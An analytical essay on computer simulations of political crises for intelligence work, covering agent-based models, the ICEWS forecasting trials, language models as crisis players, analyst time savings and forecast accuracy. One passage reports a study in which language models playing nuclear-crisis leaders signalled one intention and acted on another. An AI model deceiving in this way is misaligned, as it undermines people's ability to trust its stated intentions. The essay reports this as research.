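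The same method can test a policy. The modeller runs each future twice, changing one thing between runs. In 100 such pairs, moderate Israeli–Palestinian violence usually weakened support for US-friendly governments in the region. In another experiment, on extreme regional instability, the governments' own identity ended up dominant in 15% of futures when nobody responded. This share rose to about 25% with either repression or American diplomacy alone, and to 65% with both.

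This kind of comparison is safer than a single forecast, because some of the model's errors affect both sides equally and cancel out. But under a threshold rule like the town's, two small pushes that each fall short will often succeed together, whatever the subject. Before telling a policymaker that repression and diplomacy reinforce each other, an analyst would want to know whether the jump to 65% still appears under a different rule.

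### Working backwards from a coup

In July 2013 the Egyptian army removed President Mohamed Morsi. Lustick and colleagues Miguel Garces and Matthew Reichert used a model called Virtual Egypt to study the takeover in *Studying the Edge of the State Space* (2014). They again had few cases to study. Statisticians have methods for working with small samples of rare events, but the three proposed simulating more events instead. They alternated between looking for patterns across the runs and tracing the chain of causes within a run.

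An analyst can follow a single run of a simulation, which is not possible with a statistical model. Lustick, Alcorn and colleagues (2012), in *From theory to simulation*, argued that a modeller can start from a simulated event and go back through each point where the run might have turned out differently. This is more useful than a probability alone to an analyst whose reader asks "why would the army do that?"

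Virtual Egypt was a proof of concept, though, and the paper came out about eight months after the takeover. The simulation can show that the model's rules can produce a coup and suggest some routes to one, but not whether V-SAFT would have warned anybody in June 2013. Simulated coups also don't solve the shortage of evidence as real ones would, because a thousand of them contain no more information about Egypt than the modellers put into the rules and the starting data.

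### Leaders with values of their own

Barry Silverman, an engineer at the same university, modelled leaders first and added populations later. His toolset, StateSim, dates from the early 2000s, when his team wrote a model of rival leaders for the leader-profiling desk of a US intelligence agency. *StateSim* (Silverman, Silverman and colleagues, 2020) describes how the toolset grew. Each faction now has a leader, a core of committed followers and a fringe of less committed ones, along with stocks of economic, military and political strength. Leaders use these stocks to help or attack other factions. Followers decide whether to stay, leave, protest or fight, and their choices set the leader's political strength for the next turn.

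In textbook game theory, a leader adds up the resources an action would secure and subtracts those it would use up. StateSim adds two terms, one for changes in the leader's relationships and one for how the leader feels about the action. Suppose (with invented numbers) that an attack on northern rebels would bring the president of Y 10 units of resources and use up 4. A president who counts only resources gains 6 and attacks. If the president also strongly objects to killing fellow citizens, and that objection is worth −8, the total falls to −2 and the president doesn't attack. If the objection is worth only −1, the total is 5 and the president still attacks.

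To get these values, the modeller fills in three weighted lists for each leader: short-term goals, standards of acceptable conduct, and long-term preferences about the world. Many of the weights come from a method developed by the political psychologist Margaret Hermann, who studied 122 national leaders and identified seven traits, including distrust and the need for power. A coder scores a leader's interviews for each trait and compares the result with the average for all leaders. This avoids the problem of eliciting numbers from experts, but it assumes that leaders reveal their traits in public, and some have good reasons to hide them.

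Silverman and colleagues checked one profile against the Thai prime minister's handling of an insurgency in 2004. They compared his friendly, neutral and hostile actions with those of the simulated prime minister, and their measure of the difference was 0.045, far below their cut-off of 1. They concluded that the two were identical, which is too strong, because failing to find a difference does not show that none exists, and the test covered only one leader in one conflict.

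### Several experts in one format

V-SAFT and StateSim both leave the analyst with a problem when two specialists disagree about a country. DYMATICA, from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government weapons laboratory, is partly meant to address this. Bernard writes in *Sociocultural Behavior Influence Modelling & Assessment* that DYMATICA lets users compare and combine the views of several experts in a common format.

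The model's builders first agree on the question with the customer and read the literature. They then draw a diagram of what influences what and take it to the experts, who correct it until they are satisfied. The experts next help set the weights behind each leader's or group's decisions, such as how much a president cares about the opinions of others. The model adds up the weighted influences to get the appeal of each possible action, and converts appeal into probability with a standard formula. With two options, the probability of choosing one is 1 / (1 + e^−d), where *d* is its appeal minus the other's.

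In the earlier example of the border between Y and X, one expert's weights give reopening it a lead of 1, which makes the probability 73%. A second expert's weights put reopening behind by 0.5, which makes it 38%. In a meeting, the two might have argued about whether the president is "pragmatic". Comparing their weights in the model can show that they differ on only one, perhaps the president's regard for the army, and an analyst can then look for evidence on that. DYMATICA's sensitivity analysis similarly identifies the additional information that would most reduce the uncertainty.

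This seems a sensible use of a simulation even if its forecasts are mediocre. Bernard adds that the team checks the finished model against past behaviour where it can, and keeps adjusting it until all parties are confident that the output is useful. Because the experts must be satisfied before the work ends, their approval cannot count as a test of the model.

### The ICEWS trials

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave simulated societies their most demanding public test in the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), which began in 2007 and had different kinds of model forecast the same events. Lockheed Martin (2007) announced a first contract of $1.3 million and a target of more than 80% accuracy. Schrodt (2013), in *Quantitative Forecasting of Political Conflict*, puts the programme's funding at $40 million for 2007 to 2011 and calls it the largest quantitative project on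 conflict since the 1970s.

ICEWS forecast five kinds of event: rebellions, which aim at autonomy or independence; insurgencies, which aim to overthrow the central government; ethnic or religious violence; domestic political crises; and international crises. Much of the data came from software that read the opening sentences of some 8 million news stories and recorded who had done what to whom. Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2012), in *Stepping into the Future*, report that a little over 70% of the software's codings were correct, compared with about 80% for the best human coders. Their team at Duke University combined the news data with facts about elections, income and excluded ethnic groups in statistical models. Lustick and Silverman contributed agent-based models.

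DARPA used three measures. *Accuracy* is the share of all predictions that were correct, including predictions that nothing would happen. *Precision* is the share of predicted crises that occurred. *Recall* is the share of actual crises that the model predicted. The benchmarks were 80% for accuracy, 75% for precision and 80% for recall. In the first phase, Lockheed Martin's team met its targets for three of the five kinds of event: rebellion, insurgency, and ethnic or religious violence.

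Advertisers quote a model's accuracy, which means very little when the events it predicts are rare. Tikuisis, Carment and Samy studied 25 countries in which crises occurred in about 6% of half-month periods, so predicting "no crisis" every time would have been about 94% accurate. Their model was usually more than 90% accurate, but they judged its precision and recall inadequate.

StateSim's results show why it helps to measure precision and recall as well as accuracy. Silverman's team hired country experts, modelled Thailand, Bangladesh, Sri Lanka and Vietnam, and tuned the models on data from 2002 and 2003. A DARPA contractor then ran the models for every quarter from 2004 to 2006. This produced 240 forecasts (four countries, five kinds of event, 12 quarters), each the average of about 12 runs. Accuracy was 88%, precision 68% and recall 84%.

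Together these percentages imply that about 52 of the 240 possible events happened. StateSim predicted about 44 of them, missed 8, and raised about 21 false alarms. Always predicting "no event" would have been 78% accurate, 10 points below StateSim, but would have caught none of the events. StateSim's result is respectable. The data for 2004 to 2006 were withheld from the computer, but ICEWS began in 2007, so the experts who helped to build the models already knew what had happened in those years, including the Thai coup of September 2006.

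Silverman and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical models did better still. They recommend statistical models for early warning, and simulations like theirs for understanding a crisis and trying out responses. Their advice deserves a good deal of weight because they built a simulation themselves and have a direct comparison to support their conclusions.

### How good were the statistical models?

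The Duke team forecast all five kinds of event for 29 countries monthly, three months ahead. The table shows its results on data the models had not been fitted to. The ranking score is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen month with the event than to a randomly chosen month without it, so guessing scores 0.50.

| Event | Ranking score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
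| Rebellion | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| Insurgency | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| Ethnic or religious violence | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Domestic political crisis | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| International crisis | 0.98 | 0.03 |

The task was easier than these impressive scores make it look. The 29 countries included Australia, Japan and New Zealand, so part of a model's high ranking score comes from rating India as more prone to insurgency than New Zealand. If international crises occurred in 3% of months, someone who forecast 3% every time would have matched the Brier score of 0.03.

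Ward and colleagues also point out that researchers who keep revising a model until it does well on the held-back data have, in effect, fitted it to that data as well. They therefore tested their insurgency model on the first three months of 2011, using data that arrived after they had finished the model. It ranked the Philippines and India as most at risk, and both had insurgencies. But both insurgencies were already well under way, so a forecast of no change would have identified them too. The model also rated Bangladesh, Laos, Indonesia and Nepal as high risks, but by the project's own coding none of the four had an insurgency. Ward and colleagues count only Nepal as a false alarm, because the other three had some insurgent incidents.

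### The Arab Spring

In early 2011 protests brought down the governments of Tunisia and Egypt, and WIRED magazine criticised ICEWS for failing to predict them. *Fortune-Tellers of Foreign Policy*, on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, also criticised the project, saying it had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than Schrodt's figure, and had predicted no better than a handful of regional specialists.

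Predictive Heuristics' *Prediction versus Explanation* (2013), a post by one of the ICEWS teams, gives a good answer, which is that the system covered only Asia at the time. The 29 countries on the Duke team's list were those in the area of the US Pacific Command, and none was in the Middle East or North Africa. Human analysts, who did cover the region, did no better. David Shedd, deputy director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said of the growing discontent, "We missed that," according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. intelligence official acknowledges missed Arab Spring signs* (2012).

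The answer means that one failure should not be blamed on ICEWS, but it doesn't show that wider coverage would have helped. The same team later built a worldwide model, and four civil wars began during its test period. Shortly before fighting started in Senegal, the model put the chance of civil war there at about one in four. Its probabilities for Nigeria, Libya and Syria were low, the highest being one in ten for Syria.

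Whether one in ten counts as a miss depends on the base rate. The team's figures include 40 new civil wars in the ten years to 2009, or about four a year worldwide, so a 10% chance for a single country is many times higher than normal. Yet an analyst following the official vocabulary would have had to call it "very unlikely", and few readers would have taken that as a warning.

Lowering the probability threshold for a warning catches more wars but raises more false alarms. An earlier model by the team, fitted to data for 1999, caught only 2 of the 40 civil wars at a threshold of 50%, but raised no false alarms. At 10%, it caught 15 and raised 245 false alarms, so about one in 17 of its 260 warnings was right.

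The programme survived the criticism and grew. By the time of AFCEA's *Data Analytics Programs Help Predict Global Unrest*, an article from a US association for military communications, ICEWS had 100 models covering 177 countries. Several models forecast each event, and a formula averaged their forecasts. The article's main example is Paraguay, whose parliament removed the president in June 2012, three months after analysts using ICEWS had forecast a possible political crisis. The forecast was a success, and the coup surprised most people. To judge the forecast properly, one would need the list of other countries that ICEWS rated at equally high risk that spring.

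Lockheed Martin's product page, *Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS)*, gives two different figures for the accuracy of the combined forecasts, above 80% and above 90%. It doesn't report precision or recall.

### Language models as players

StateSim's builders had to write down what a leader values, whereas a researcher using a language model can simply describe the leader. In the prompt, the researcher sets out the situation, assigns the model a role and asks for a move, which may be free text or a choice from a menu. In a full simulation, a program or an umpire then works out the consequences and adds them to the prompt for the next turn. At the end, the researcher measures outcomes such as how many players attacked or how severe their moves were.

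This is much less work, and the players can respond to things no programmer anticipated, but nobody can inspect the rules they follow. An analyst can print out the weights behind a StateSim president and dispute them, whereas a language model's assumptions about presidents come from its training, and the reasons it gives for a move may not be what produced the move.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models with students at American universities who had taken part in four crisis exercises. The exercises covered the Middle East, Taiwan and the US–China trade war, the Arctic, and a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students played one country or organisation and, in each round, chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. The wildfire exercise had one round and the others had two.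 The researchers gave the models the same briefings and menus and counted how often each model chose the same action as the students.

| Model | Agreement in round 1 | Agreement in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

A player picking at random from three to six options would match the students between 17% and 33% of the time. Four of the models did clearly better than that in the first round, but none did in the second. The differences between the leading models are small. In the first round, Gemini matched the students on five more of the 63 decisions than ChatGPT did.

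Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people start from similar rules of thumb and then update their strategies differently, but the study's design could also explain the difference. The students heard and discussed the results of round 1 before they chose again, whereas the prompt printed in the paper asks the model to decide for every country in both rounds in a single reply. A model answering that prompt would have based its second-round choices on its own version of round 1, in which the other countries had made different moves. Those choices could have been reasonable in that version and still have differed from the students'. Playing every side at once also removes the uncertainty about the opponent that makes a crisis dangerous.

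The researchers also rated the severity of each action on a six-point scale. All six models chose significantly harsher actions in the second round, Mistral most and Qwen least. The students escalated too, but moderately. The models' written reasons relied heavily on stability and cooperation. About a third had "strategic stability and de-escalation" as their main theme, and Solopova and colleagues conclude that the reasons were rarely openly adversarial. The labels may partly explain this, since their definition of that theme also covers deterrence and the balance of power. A reason that justified a naval deployment as deterrence would have gone into the same category as one that called for talks.

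Language models can be adversarial in other settings. Solopova and colleagues describe Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which language models played opposing leaders over many turns of a nuclear crisis. The models signalled one intention and acted on another, and reasoned about what their opponent believed. The two studies may have used different models, but they also used different games. A model that is given a menu of diplomatic options and asked to play all sides has little reason to deceive anyone. An analyst who uses a model to predict a foreign leader's behaviour should therefore expect the prediction to change with the set-up, and should try several set-ups.

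Agreement with students would not make these simulations accurate, because students are neither foreign leaders nor experts on them. Solopova and colleagues say that they measured similarity, not the quality of a strategy. To test a forecast, someone would have to give a model a real leader's situation before the leader acts, record how often it chooses each move over many runs, compare that with what the leader does, and repeat this for many leaders.

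### Plausible runs and real probabilities

Builders of simulations often cite the reactions of people who know the subject as evidence for them. StateSim drove a training system in which officers planned operations against a simulated insurgent network in Afghanistan. It passed three-day acceptance tests at seven US Army schools, where users judged whether the simulated people behaved realistically. Lustick's team held sessions with two country specialists, who found V-SAFT's approach "compelling" for Egypt, Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand, according to the page for *Replication Materials for "The simulation manifesto"*.

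Such checks catch gross errors, like a model in which Kurds join a Sunni militia, but they provide little evidence about how well a model forecasts. The specialist compares the run with what they already believe, so they will find a model realistic if it repeats their own mistakes, and may think it is broken if it correctly shows a surprising collapse. Most crises could also plausibly end in opposite ways, and a simulation can produce a believable story for each ending.

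Matching history is a harder test but has a similar flaw. Kwakkel and Auping (2021), in *Reaction*, note that quite different mechanisms can lead to the same outcome. Suppose governments fall in one model of Y because the army is underpaid, and in another because bread is expensive. Both models might reproduce the past 20 years equally well, but their forecasts would diverge as soon as a government raised soldiers' pay and let the price of bread rise.

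Even a model with the right mechanisms does not automatically produce a probability. Suppose that a coup in Y requires both an economic slump and a split in the army, and that the modeller makes each of them happen in 20% of runs. If the computer draws them independently, both occur in 4% of runs. If they always occur together because slumps split the army, both occur in 20%. The rules for what causes a coup are the same in both versions, but the forecasts differ by a factor of five because of a choice about the inputs that few readers would notice. Kwakkel and Auping make the general point that the share of runs with a given outcome depends on how the modeller sampled the starting conditions, so it cannot simply be treated as a real-world probability.

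To estimate the chance of any crisis at all, the Duke team working on ICEWS combined its five separate forecasts as if they were independent. Under that assumption, five probabilities of 25% give a 76% chance that at least one event occurs. The combined forecast predicted too many crises, as one would expect if insurgencies, ethnic violence and political crises tend to occur in the same countries at the same time.

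More runs do not help with this, because they reduce only random sampling error, which matters when there are few runs. If an event has a 20% chance in the model, 12 runs will miss it entirely about 7% of the time. With 1,000 runs, the chance of missing it is negligible and the result will be close to 20%, even if the model's figure is wrong.

A track record does help. If events that a model gave a 20% chance happened 35% of the time, a user can learn to read its 20% as 35%. This requires a long series of similar forecasts with known outcomes. ICEWS had such a series for insurgencies, but nobody will ever have one for the secession of Punjab. Banks and Hooten's *Statistical Challenges in Agent-Based Modeling* describes the validation of agent-based models as underdeveloped and says statisticians are still learning how to state the uncertainty of the models' results.

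Some modellers conclude that prediction is the wrong standard for judging models. Kwakkel and Auping were commenting on *The Simulation Manifesto*, a 2021 essay in which Lustick and Philip Tetlock, the critic of Bueno de Mesquita's record, argued for more simulations grounded in social theory. Its main case was a V-SAFT study of the coming election in Bangladesh, done for the US government in 2013. Lustick and Tetlock treated the real future as one draw from the large set of simulated ones. Kwakkel and Auping would rather judge such a model by how useful planners find it than by its Brier score. In *Forecasts and decisions*, another reply to the essay, Popper, Lempert and colleagues (2021) similarly argue that under deep uncertainty models should be judged by whether they improve decisions rather than predictions.

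This has some merit, because a planner who wants a policy that will work in many different futures needs a wide range of scenarios more than a precise probability for each. Lustick himself says simulation tools can never provide discrete answers to specific questions about what will happen. But perceived usefulness is a weak check on a forecast, since a model that is presented confidently and illustrated well can seem useful and still be wrong.

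Kwakkel and Auping write that planners can learn from an outcome that never appears in any run, but their own example shows the danger of treating such an outcome as impossible. They cite a study of the American shale boom whose simulations showed low oil prices from 2010 to 2020 and never high ones. NATO officials who heard the results had expected otherwise. Oil sold for more than $100 a barrel for most of the period from 2011 to the middle of 2014, then lost about half its value in six months. A planner who had ruled out high prices because no run produced them would have been wrong for more than three years before prices fell.

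## Do simulation tools save analysts' time?

The usual argument for giving analysts simulations is that a computer can follow thousands of paths a crisis might take, far more than a person could, so analysts can spend their time framing the question, checking the result and explaining it. Sandia National Laboratories' product page for its model of leaders and groups, *DYMATICA*, promises that analysts will be able to assess "higher-order (cascading)" reactions to events. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) argue in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* that an agency can free people for other work if they can come in late in the process instead of at every step.

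Simulation tools save analysts' time only if the extra paths they generate are worth having, the model takes less time to prepare than the work it replaces, and somebody can check its output quickly. The saved time is useful only if analysts spend it improving their analysis rather than just producing more.

### Thousands of paths

Computers can examine more paths than people can. If a crisis unfolds over six moves with four options each, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible paths. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each would need about 680 hours, or 17 working weeks. Silverman and colleagues write that in StateSim, a leader facing only two rivals has trillions of possible strategies. That is too many even for the computer to examine, so the user picks a few courses of action to try.

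Analysts pick three or four likely paths and think those through, so a simulation saves them perhaps a few days. No analyst would have spent 17 weeks working through all the paths. Examining the other 4,000 is extra work by the computer, and it is valuable only if it changes what the analyst writes.

Simulation tools sometimes don't save analysts' time, because they produce conclusions that people could have reached without them. Balakrishnan and colleagues note that if a model forecasts stability in Denmark and instability in Niger, most policymakers would say they hadn't needed a model for that. In a StateSim study of Latvia, Russia overran the country once NATO and the EU withdrew their support. A specialist on the Baltic states reviewed the runs and said the model gave the same advice as he would, with more detail. Silverman and colleagues present this as a sign of realism, but an agency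 that already employs such a specialist could get the same advice from him.

Simulations should help more where an agency has no specialist. Balakrishnan and colleagues expect them to be particularly valuable for regions that intelligence services usually neglect. Lustick and Tetlock (2021) write in *The simulation manifesto* that, in the years after the September 11 attacks, analysts had to judge how likely threats were from many kinds of actor, which the area specialists on most desks were poorly equipped to do. But a desk without a specialist also has nobody who would notice when the model is wrong.

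### Building a country

The time needed to build a model is unusually well documented for StateSim. In the early years, the team paid three experts per country to fill in a web questionnaire of 80 tables. A government's own desk expert could do it in three to five days, while other people needed two weeks or more. That makes at least 9 to 15 days of expert time per country, before the modellers reconciled the answers, compared them with about four dozen databases and tested the model on past events. The whole process took weeks. Silverman and colleagues call this lead time "a major obstacle", because analysts in a crisis often have only a few hours to give their bosses a set of options.

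The team sped this up in two ways. After modelling 18 or 20 countries, it had a stock of characters it could reuse, including six insurgent leaders and eight military dictators. It could adapt its model of Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, who led al-Qaeda in Iraq, to represent Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Reusing characters cut the work from weeks to days. The team then wrote software that fills in much of a new model from public databases on economies, ethnic groups and public opinion.

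In 2019 three small groups from the UK Ministry of Defence tried the new version. Each needed about 12 hours to build a model and run it, including at least one intervention. One group of three modelled Estonia. In 2020, after further improvements, a new group of three modelled Estonia in 2.5 hours.

That is a large gain over an older version of StateSim, but nobody timed analysts answering the same question without the tool. The automatic data also come from different years, and Silverman and colleagues warn users to check them and update them by hand. For example, during the Belarusian protests of 2020, Silverman built and ran a model of the country in two hours. It produced the demonstrations and strikes, but not the government's arrests and torture of demonstrators. He writes that a few minutes spent adjusting the government leader would fix much of this, which is probably true for someone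 who has been following the news from Belarus.

### When the tool pays for itself

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a question about country Y takes an analyst 40 hours by hand. With a simulation, it takes 10 hours to elicit ratings from experts and 6 hours to check the output, which saves 24 hours per question. But building the model first takes 200 hours. Eight questions save only 192 hours, so the agency comes out ahead from the ninth question on.

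Whether simulation tools save analysts' time depends on how long checking takes and how much work it takes to keep the model current, both of which the leverage argument tends to leave out.

| Assumptions | Hours saved per question | Ahead from question |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 24 | 9 |
| Checking takes 20 hours, not 6 | 10 | 21 |
| 10 hours of upkeep a month, one question a month | 14 | 15 |
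| 10 hours of upkeep a month, one question every three months | −6 | never |

In the last case, three months of upkeep take 30 hours and the question saves only 24. A model of a country that policymakers rarely ask about may therefore never save as much time as it takes, although the extra paths should be most useful for neglected countries. Models also go out of date. If the model of Y lasts two years, about as long as Senturion's makers expected their forecasts to stay useful, and is used for one question a month, the net saving after upkeep is 24 × 14 − 200 = 136 hours, or less than four weeks of one analyst's time.

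Different kinds of simulation take up time at different stages. A stakeholder model needs little building once the program exists, but every question needs new ratings. An agent-based model takes a lot of work to build, but a second question about the same country then takes little. A language model playing a leader needs hardly any building or elicitation, so it could save time even on the first question, unless checking its output takes almost as long as doing the analysis by hand.

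An analyst can accurately report that a tool saves time even if the agency as a whole spends more. A contractor usually builds the tool, and the elicitation takes time from specialists, who are the scarcest people involved.

### Why checking is slow

In six hours, an analyst can confirm that the ratings are current, change a few of them and read through some runs, but does not have time to find out whether the model's 60% estimate should have been 35%.

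*From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the US Army War College, explains why it is hard to know when to trust a prediction. If a system describes the present, such as the state of a supply chain, users can decide whether to trust it by looking at the quality of its data and its past performance. These signs help least with predictions, because nobody can know in advance whether a prediction is true. Even the outcome may not show whether the system was right, since a plan that failed may still have been the best one available.

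Proper checking therefore requires a separate programme of work. Lustick's firm wrote six quarterly validation reports on V-SAFT between August 2012 and December 2013, according to the page for *Replication Materials for "The simulation manifesto"*. It also examined in detail the data and theory behind its model of Venezuela. No analyst could do this for a single question. An agency would have to pay for it as part of the model's upkeep, so in the example, the third and fourth rows of the table would be more realistic than the first.

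### An icon on the desktop

Analysts may lose time even with a tool that runs quickly. Stanley Feder blamed the CIA's culture for analysts' neglect of Policon. Two decades later, in *Athena's Prism*, Silverman, Rees and colleagues put more of the blame on the tools. The diplomacy game of that name grew out of the same project as StateSim's first leaders, and its designers began by surveying the software analysts already had.

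They found that engineers and quantitative specialists had designed most of the tools for people who had studied history, politics or languages and were uncomfortable with numbers. Few tools helped with the intentions of a particular person, such as a head of state or a terrorist leader. The tools also interrupted the analysts' work and took too long for a short production schedule. Developers who promised "integration" often meant that they had put an icon on the desktop. The analyst then had to leave the draft, open another program, and copy the results back by hand. The designers thought it would be much more useful to send the results straight into the analyst's Word template.

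Athena's Prism was designed to take no more than about two hours, but a session took three to seven players two to three hours, or between 6 and 21 hours of staff time. One of the existing games its designers looked at needed 40 to 80 players for eight hours, or at least 320 hours of staff time. Analysts who tried Athena's Prism found it believable and said it produced new ideas. The designers left whether it improved on current practice as a question for further testing.

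They based their complaints about other tools on a market survey and experience, and did not time anyone. But the complaints are specific, and suggest that the calculation for country Y leaves out some of the time analysts spend. If moving between programs, reformatting results and recording sources adds 4 hours to each question, the saving falls from 24 hours to 20, and the tool breaks even on the tenth question.

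### What has anyone measured?

Public evidence on how much time AI saves intelligence analysts is limited. Economists have better data on other workers. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming publish quarterly estimates, from late 2024 to early 2026, of the share of working hours that generative AI saves. They ask people who used it at work in the past week how many more hours they would have needed without it.

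The series closest to analysts' work covers the information industry, which includes publishers, broadcasters and software firms. It is a better guide than a consultancy's projection because respondents describe a week they have just worked. But they still have to guess how long that work would have taken without the tool, and saving an editor an hour on a summary is quite different from saving an analyst time on forecasting a coup. A better study would give similar questions to analysts with and without a simulation, record all the hours, including the modellers', and score the forecasts afterwards.

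Savings are more plausible when a simulation tool replaces a war game with human players. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* estimates that an analytical game typically costs the US government hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, and criticizes the lack of open accounting for these costs. Johns Hopkins APL (2025), a university laboratory that works for the military, is adding language models to a standard military simulation to make such exercises more efficient. Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues (2025), in *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, describe how the CIA and In-Q-Tel, the investment firm that finds technology for it, have studied ways for people and conversational AI to play together. Software can save a great deal if an agency would otherwise have flown in 40 officials for a day, but most questions analysts receive would never have justified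 a game.

### A platform with more than a thousand staff

Balakrishnan and colleagues propose the largest version of the idea. Their report is a joint project of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, and a security centre at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. They want the American and British intelligence services to work in three phases towards a single simulation of the causes of conflict and stability, which would be run thousands of times to show the different ways a war might start.

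| Phase | Staff | Start-up cost | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect and standardise data on conflicts | 40–300 | under $10 million | $10–60 million |
| Run many separate models to assist analysts | 1,200–1,300 | $220–560 million | $240–460 million |
| Build one integrated simulation | 400–600 | $520–1,060 million | $80–120 million |

These figures are very rough. Balakrishnan and colleagues took them from a 2019 estimate of the staff and facility costs of new military space organisations, choosing a similar organisation for each phase. They add that the total could be much higher if the workforce grew to the size of a military department.

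The middle phase looks doubtful as a way of saving labour. If 1,200 people each work 1,600 hours a year, they use 1.92 million hours. At 24 hours saved per question, the models would have to help with 80,000 questions a year to break even. Analysts would also have the extra work of comparing the outputs of several models that rest on different views of how the world works. Balakrishnan and colleagues write that the models in this phase needn't be accurate so long as they are "thought-provoking". That is a reasonable aim for a tool meant to generate ideas, but a provocative and inaccurate forecast still takes up an analyst's time.

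The proposal's better justification is earlier warning, since a few extra days before an invasion could be worth far more than the analysts' hours saved. The team set out to do a full cost-benefit analysis but found that difficult for technology that doesn't exist yet. It suggests testing a model by giving it only what analysts knew before Pearl Harbor, September 11 or the Arab Spring, and seeing whether it would have predicted them. But the modellers would already know how each case ended, and testing three famous surprises wouldn't show how many false alarms the model would raise in ordinary years.

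### More understanding or more output

An analyst who works 1,600 hours a year and spends 40 hours on each question can answer 40 questions a year. If a simulation tool cuts the time to 16 hours, the analyst can answer 100. An agency could instead keep the number at 40 and leave the analyst 960 hours for reading, travel and language study. The leverage argument assumes that agencies will use the time in something like this second way, but that decision belongs to managers and policymakers, who can count reports more easily than they can measure an analyst's understanding.

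Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, wrote *Judgment Under Tempo* for the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*. Edmondson argues that digital systems have made it faster to bring information together and present it, but that platforms that reward speed and clear presentation gradually make it harder to sustain deep understanding, or to hold back from a conclusion that the evidence does not support. Nobody intends this, and it rarely causes an immediate error. Edmondson wants analysts to choose their approach to a problem explicitly, so that they notice when they are trading depth for speed.

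In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, is more worried about being slow. Schlickenmaier argues that generative AI is adding to the pressure on agencies to radically change how they meet their customers' demands, and that the intelligence community could otherwise become obsolete before it realises. The essay sets out six forms of "software-defined intelligence", with investments and policy changes to support them. Schlickenmaier gave a similar warning in an earlier article, *Agile Analysis*, and proposed a seven-step process for teams of analysts, collection experts, data engineers and software developers.

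Both could be right. An agency will lose readers if it answers late, and will eventually mislead them if it answers quickly without understanding the country. But the loss of readers becomes visible within months, while the damage Edmondson describes may take years to appear, so an agency that waits for evidence will tend to choose speed. Edmondson's argument is also about digital systems in general, not simulations. Building a stakeholder model can usefully slow an analyst down, because someone has to write out who matters and why.

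Speed can also limit what the analyst considers. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap" for military commanders, in which an AI system sorts the options beforehand and some never reach the commander. The article attributes this to institutions that value throughput and tempo over deliberation. The same could happen with a political simulation, whose thousands of runs all use the same list of actors and possible actions. An analyst with 100 questions to answer in a year probably won't stop to consider who is missing from the list, though one with a free week might.

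### Learning enough to check the model

The people who check models today mostly learned their subjects by doing the work that the models would take over. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, describes sense-making as central to that work. A junior analyst who spends a week reading about country Y's army produces one paragraph, but also begins to learn which generals dislike each other. If software writes the paragraph, the agency still gets it, but the analyst learns much less.

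Suppose a question takes 40 hours to answer by hand, including 25 spent reading about the country, but 16 hours with the tool, including only 5 of reading. In a year, a junior analyst working by hand answers 40 questions and reads for 1,000 hours, while one using the tool answers 100 questions but reads for only 500 hours. If becoming an expert takes 5,000 hours of reading, the first analyst needs five years and the second needs ten. The agency would not notice this delay at first, because its older experts would still catch mistakes.

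Silverman and colleagues see StateSim's ease of use as a benefit because it lets analysts without modelling skills build a reasonable first model of a country. They add that the model will be better if the analysts consult experts or study the country "at least minimally". A tool can help a beginner in this way, but a beginner who had read only that much about Belarus might not have noticed that the arrests were missing. Balakrishnan and colleagues raise a related concern, that agencies may end up using skilled analysts to label data for the machines unless they also hire data scientists and specialists in testing AI.

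The worry is plausible, but for intelligence analysts it is still a prediction, and there are reasons to doubt the worst version. An analyst who answers 100 questions a year gets more forecasting practice than one who answers 40, and could learn a lot from it if somebody scored the results. Simulations can also teach. Silverman and colleagues report that country experts who filled in the questionnaire and saw the consequences often found gaps and contradictions in their own views. A junior analyst would remember misreading a rival in a game longer than a briefing on misperception. In one session of Athena's Prism, the player who led a Western country was sure that a rival leader was hostile. The rival's player said afterwards that they had wanted an alliance all along but saw no way to get one.

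In both cases, people learned because they committed to a view before finding out what followed from it. An agency could keep that habit by having junior analysts answer every fifth question by hand before they see the model's output. In the example of country Y, each of those questions would take 56 hours instead of 16, and the tool would begin to save time overall from the twelfth question instead of the ninth.

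## Do models forecast better than analysts?

No published test seems to have compared working intelligence analysts with a current model on the same questions on the same day. Researchers have scored analysts' forecasts against events and compared models with skilled amateurs and professional forecasters. Any comparison of analysts with models therefore has to be inferred from those two sets of results.

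Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, write that most intelligence organisations do not track how accurate their forecasts are, and so do not know what biases their analysts have. One Canadian office did track its accuracy. *Assessing estimative accuracy* argues that doing so would be easier and more useful than people in intelligence assume.

### The Canadian record

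Between 2005 and 2011, analysts covering the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit assigned probabilities to their forecasts, from 0 to 10 chances in 10, which appeared only in internal drafts. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts against outcomes established by outside experts.

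The analysts' forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074. A forecaster who always gave the overall frequency of the events would have scored 0.240. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at telling what would happen from what would not.

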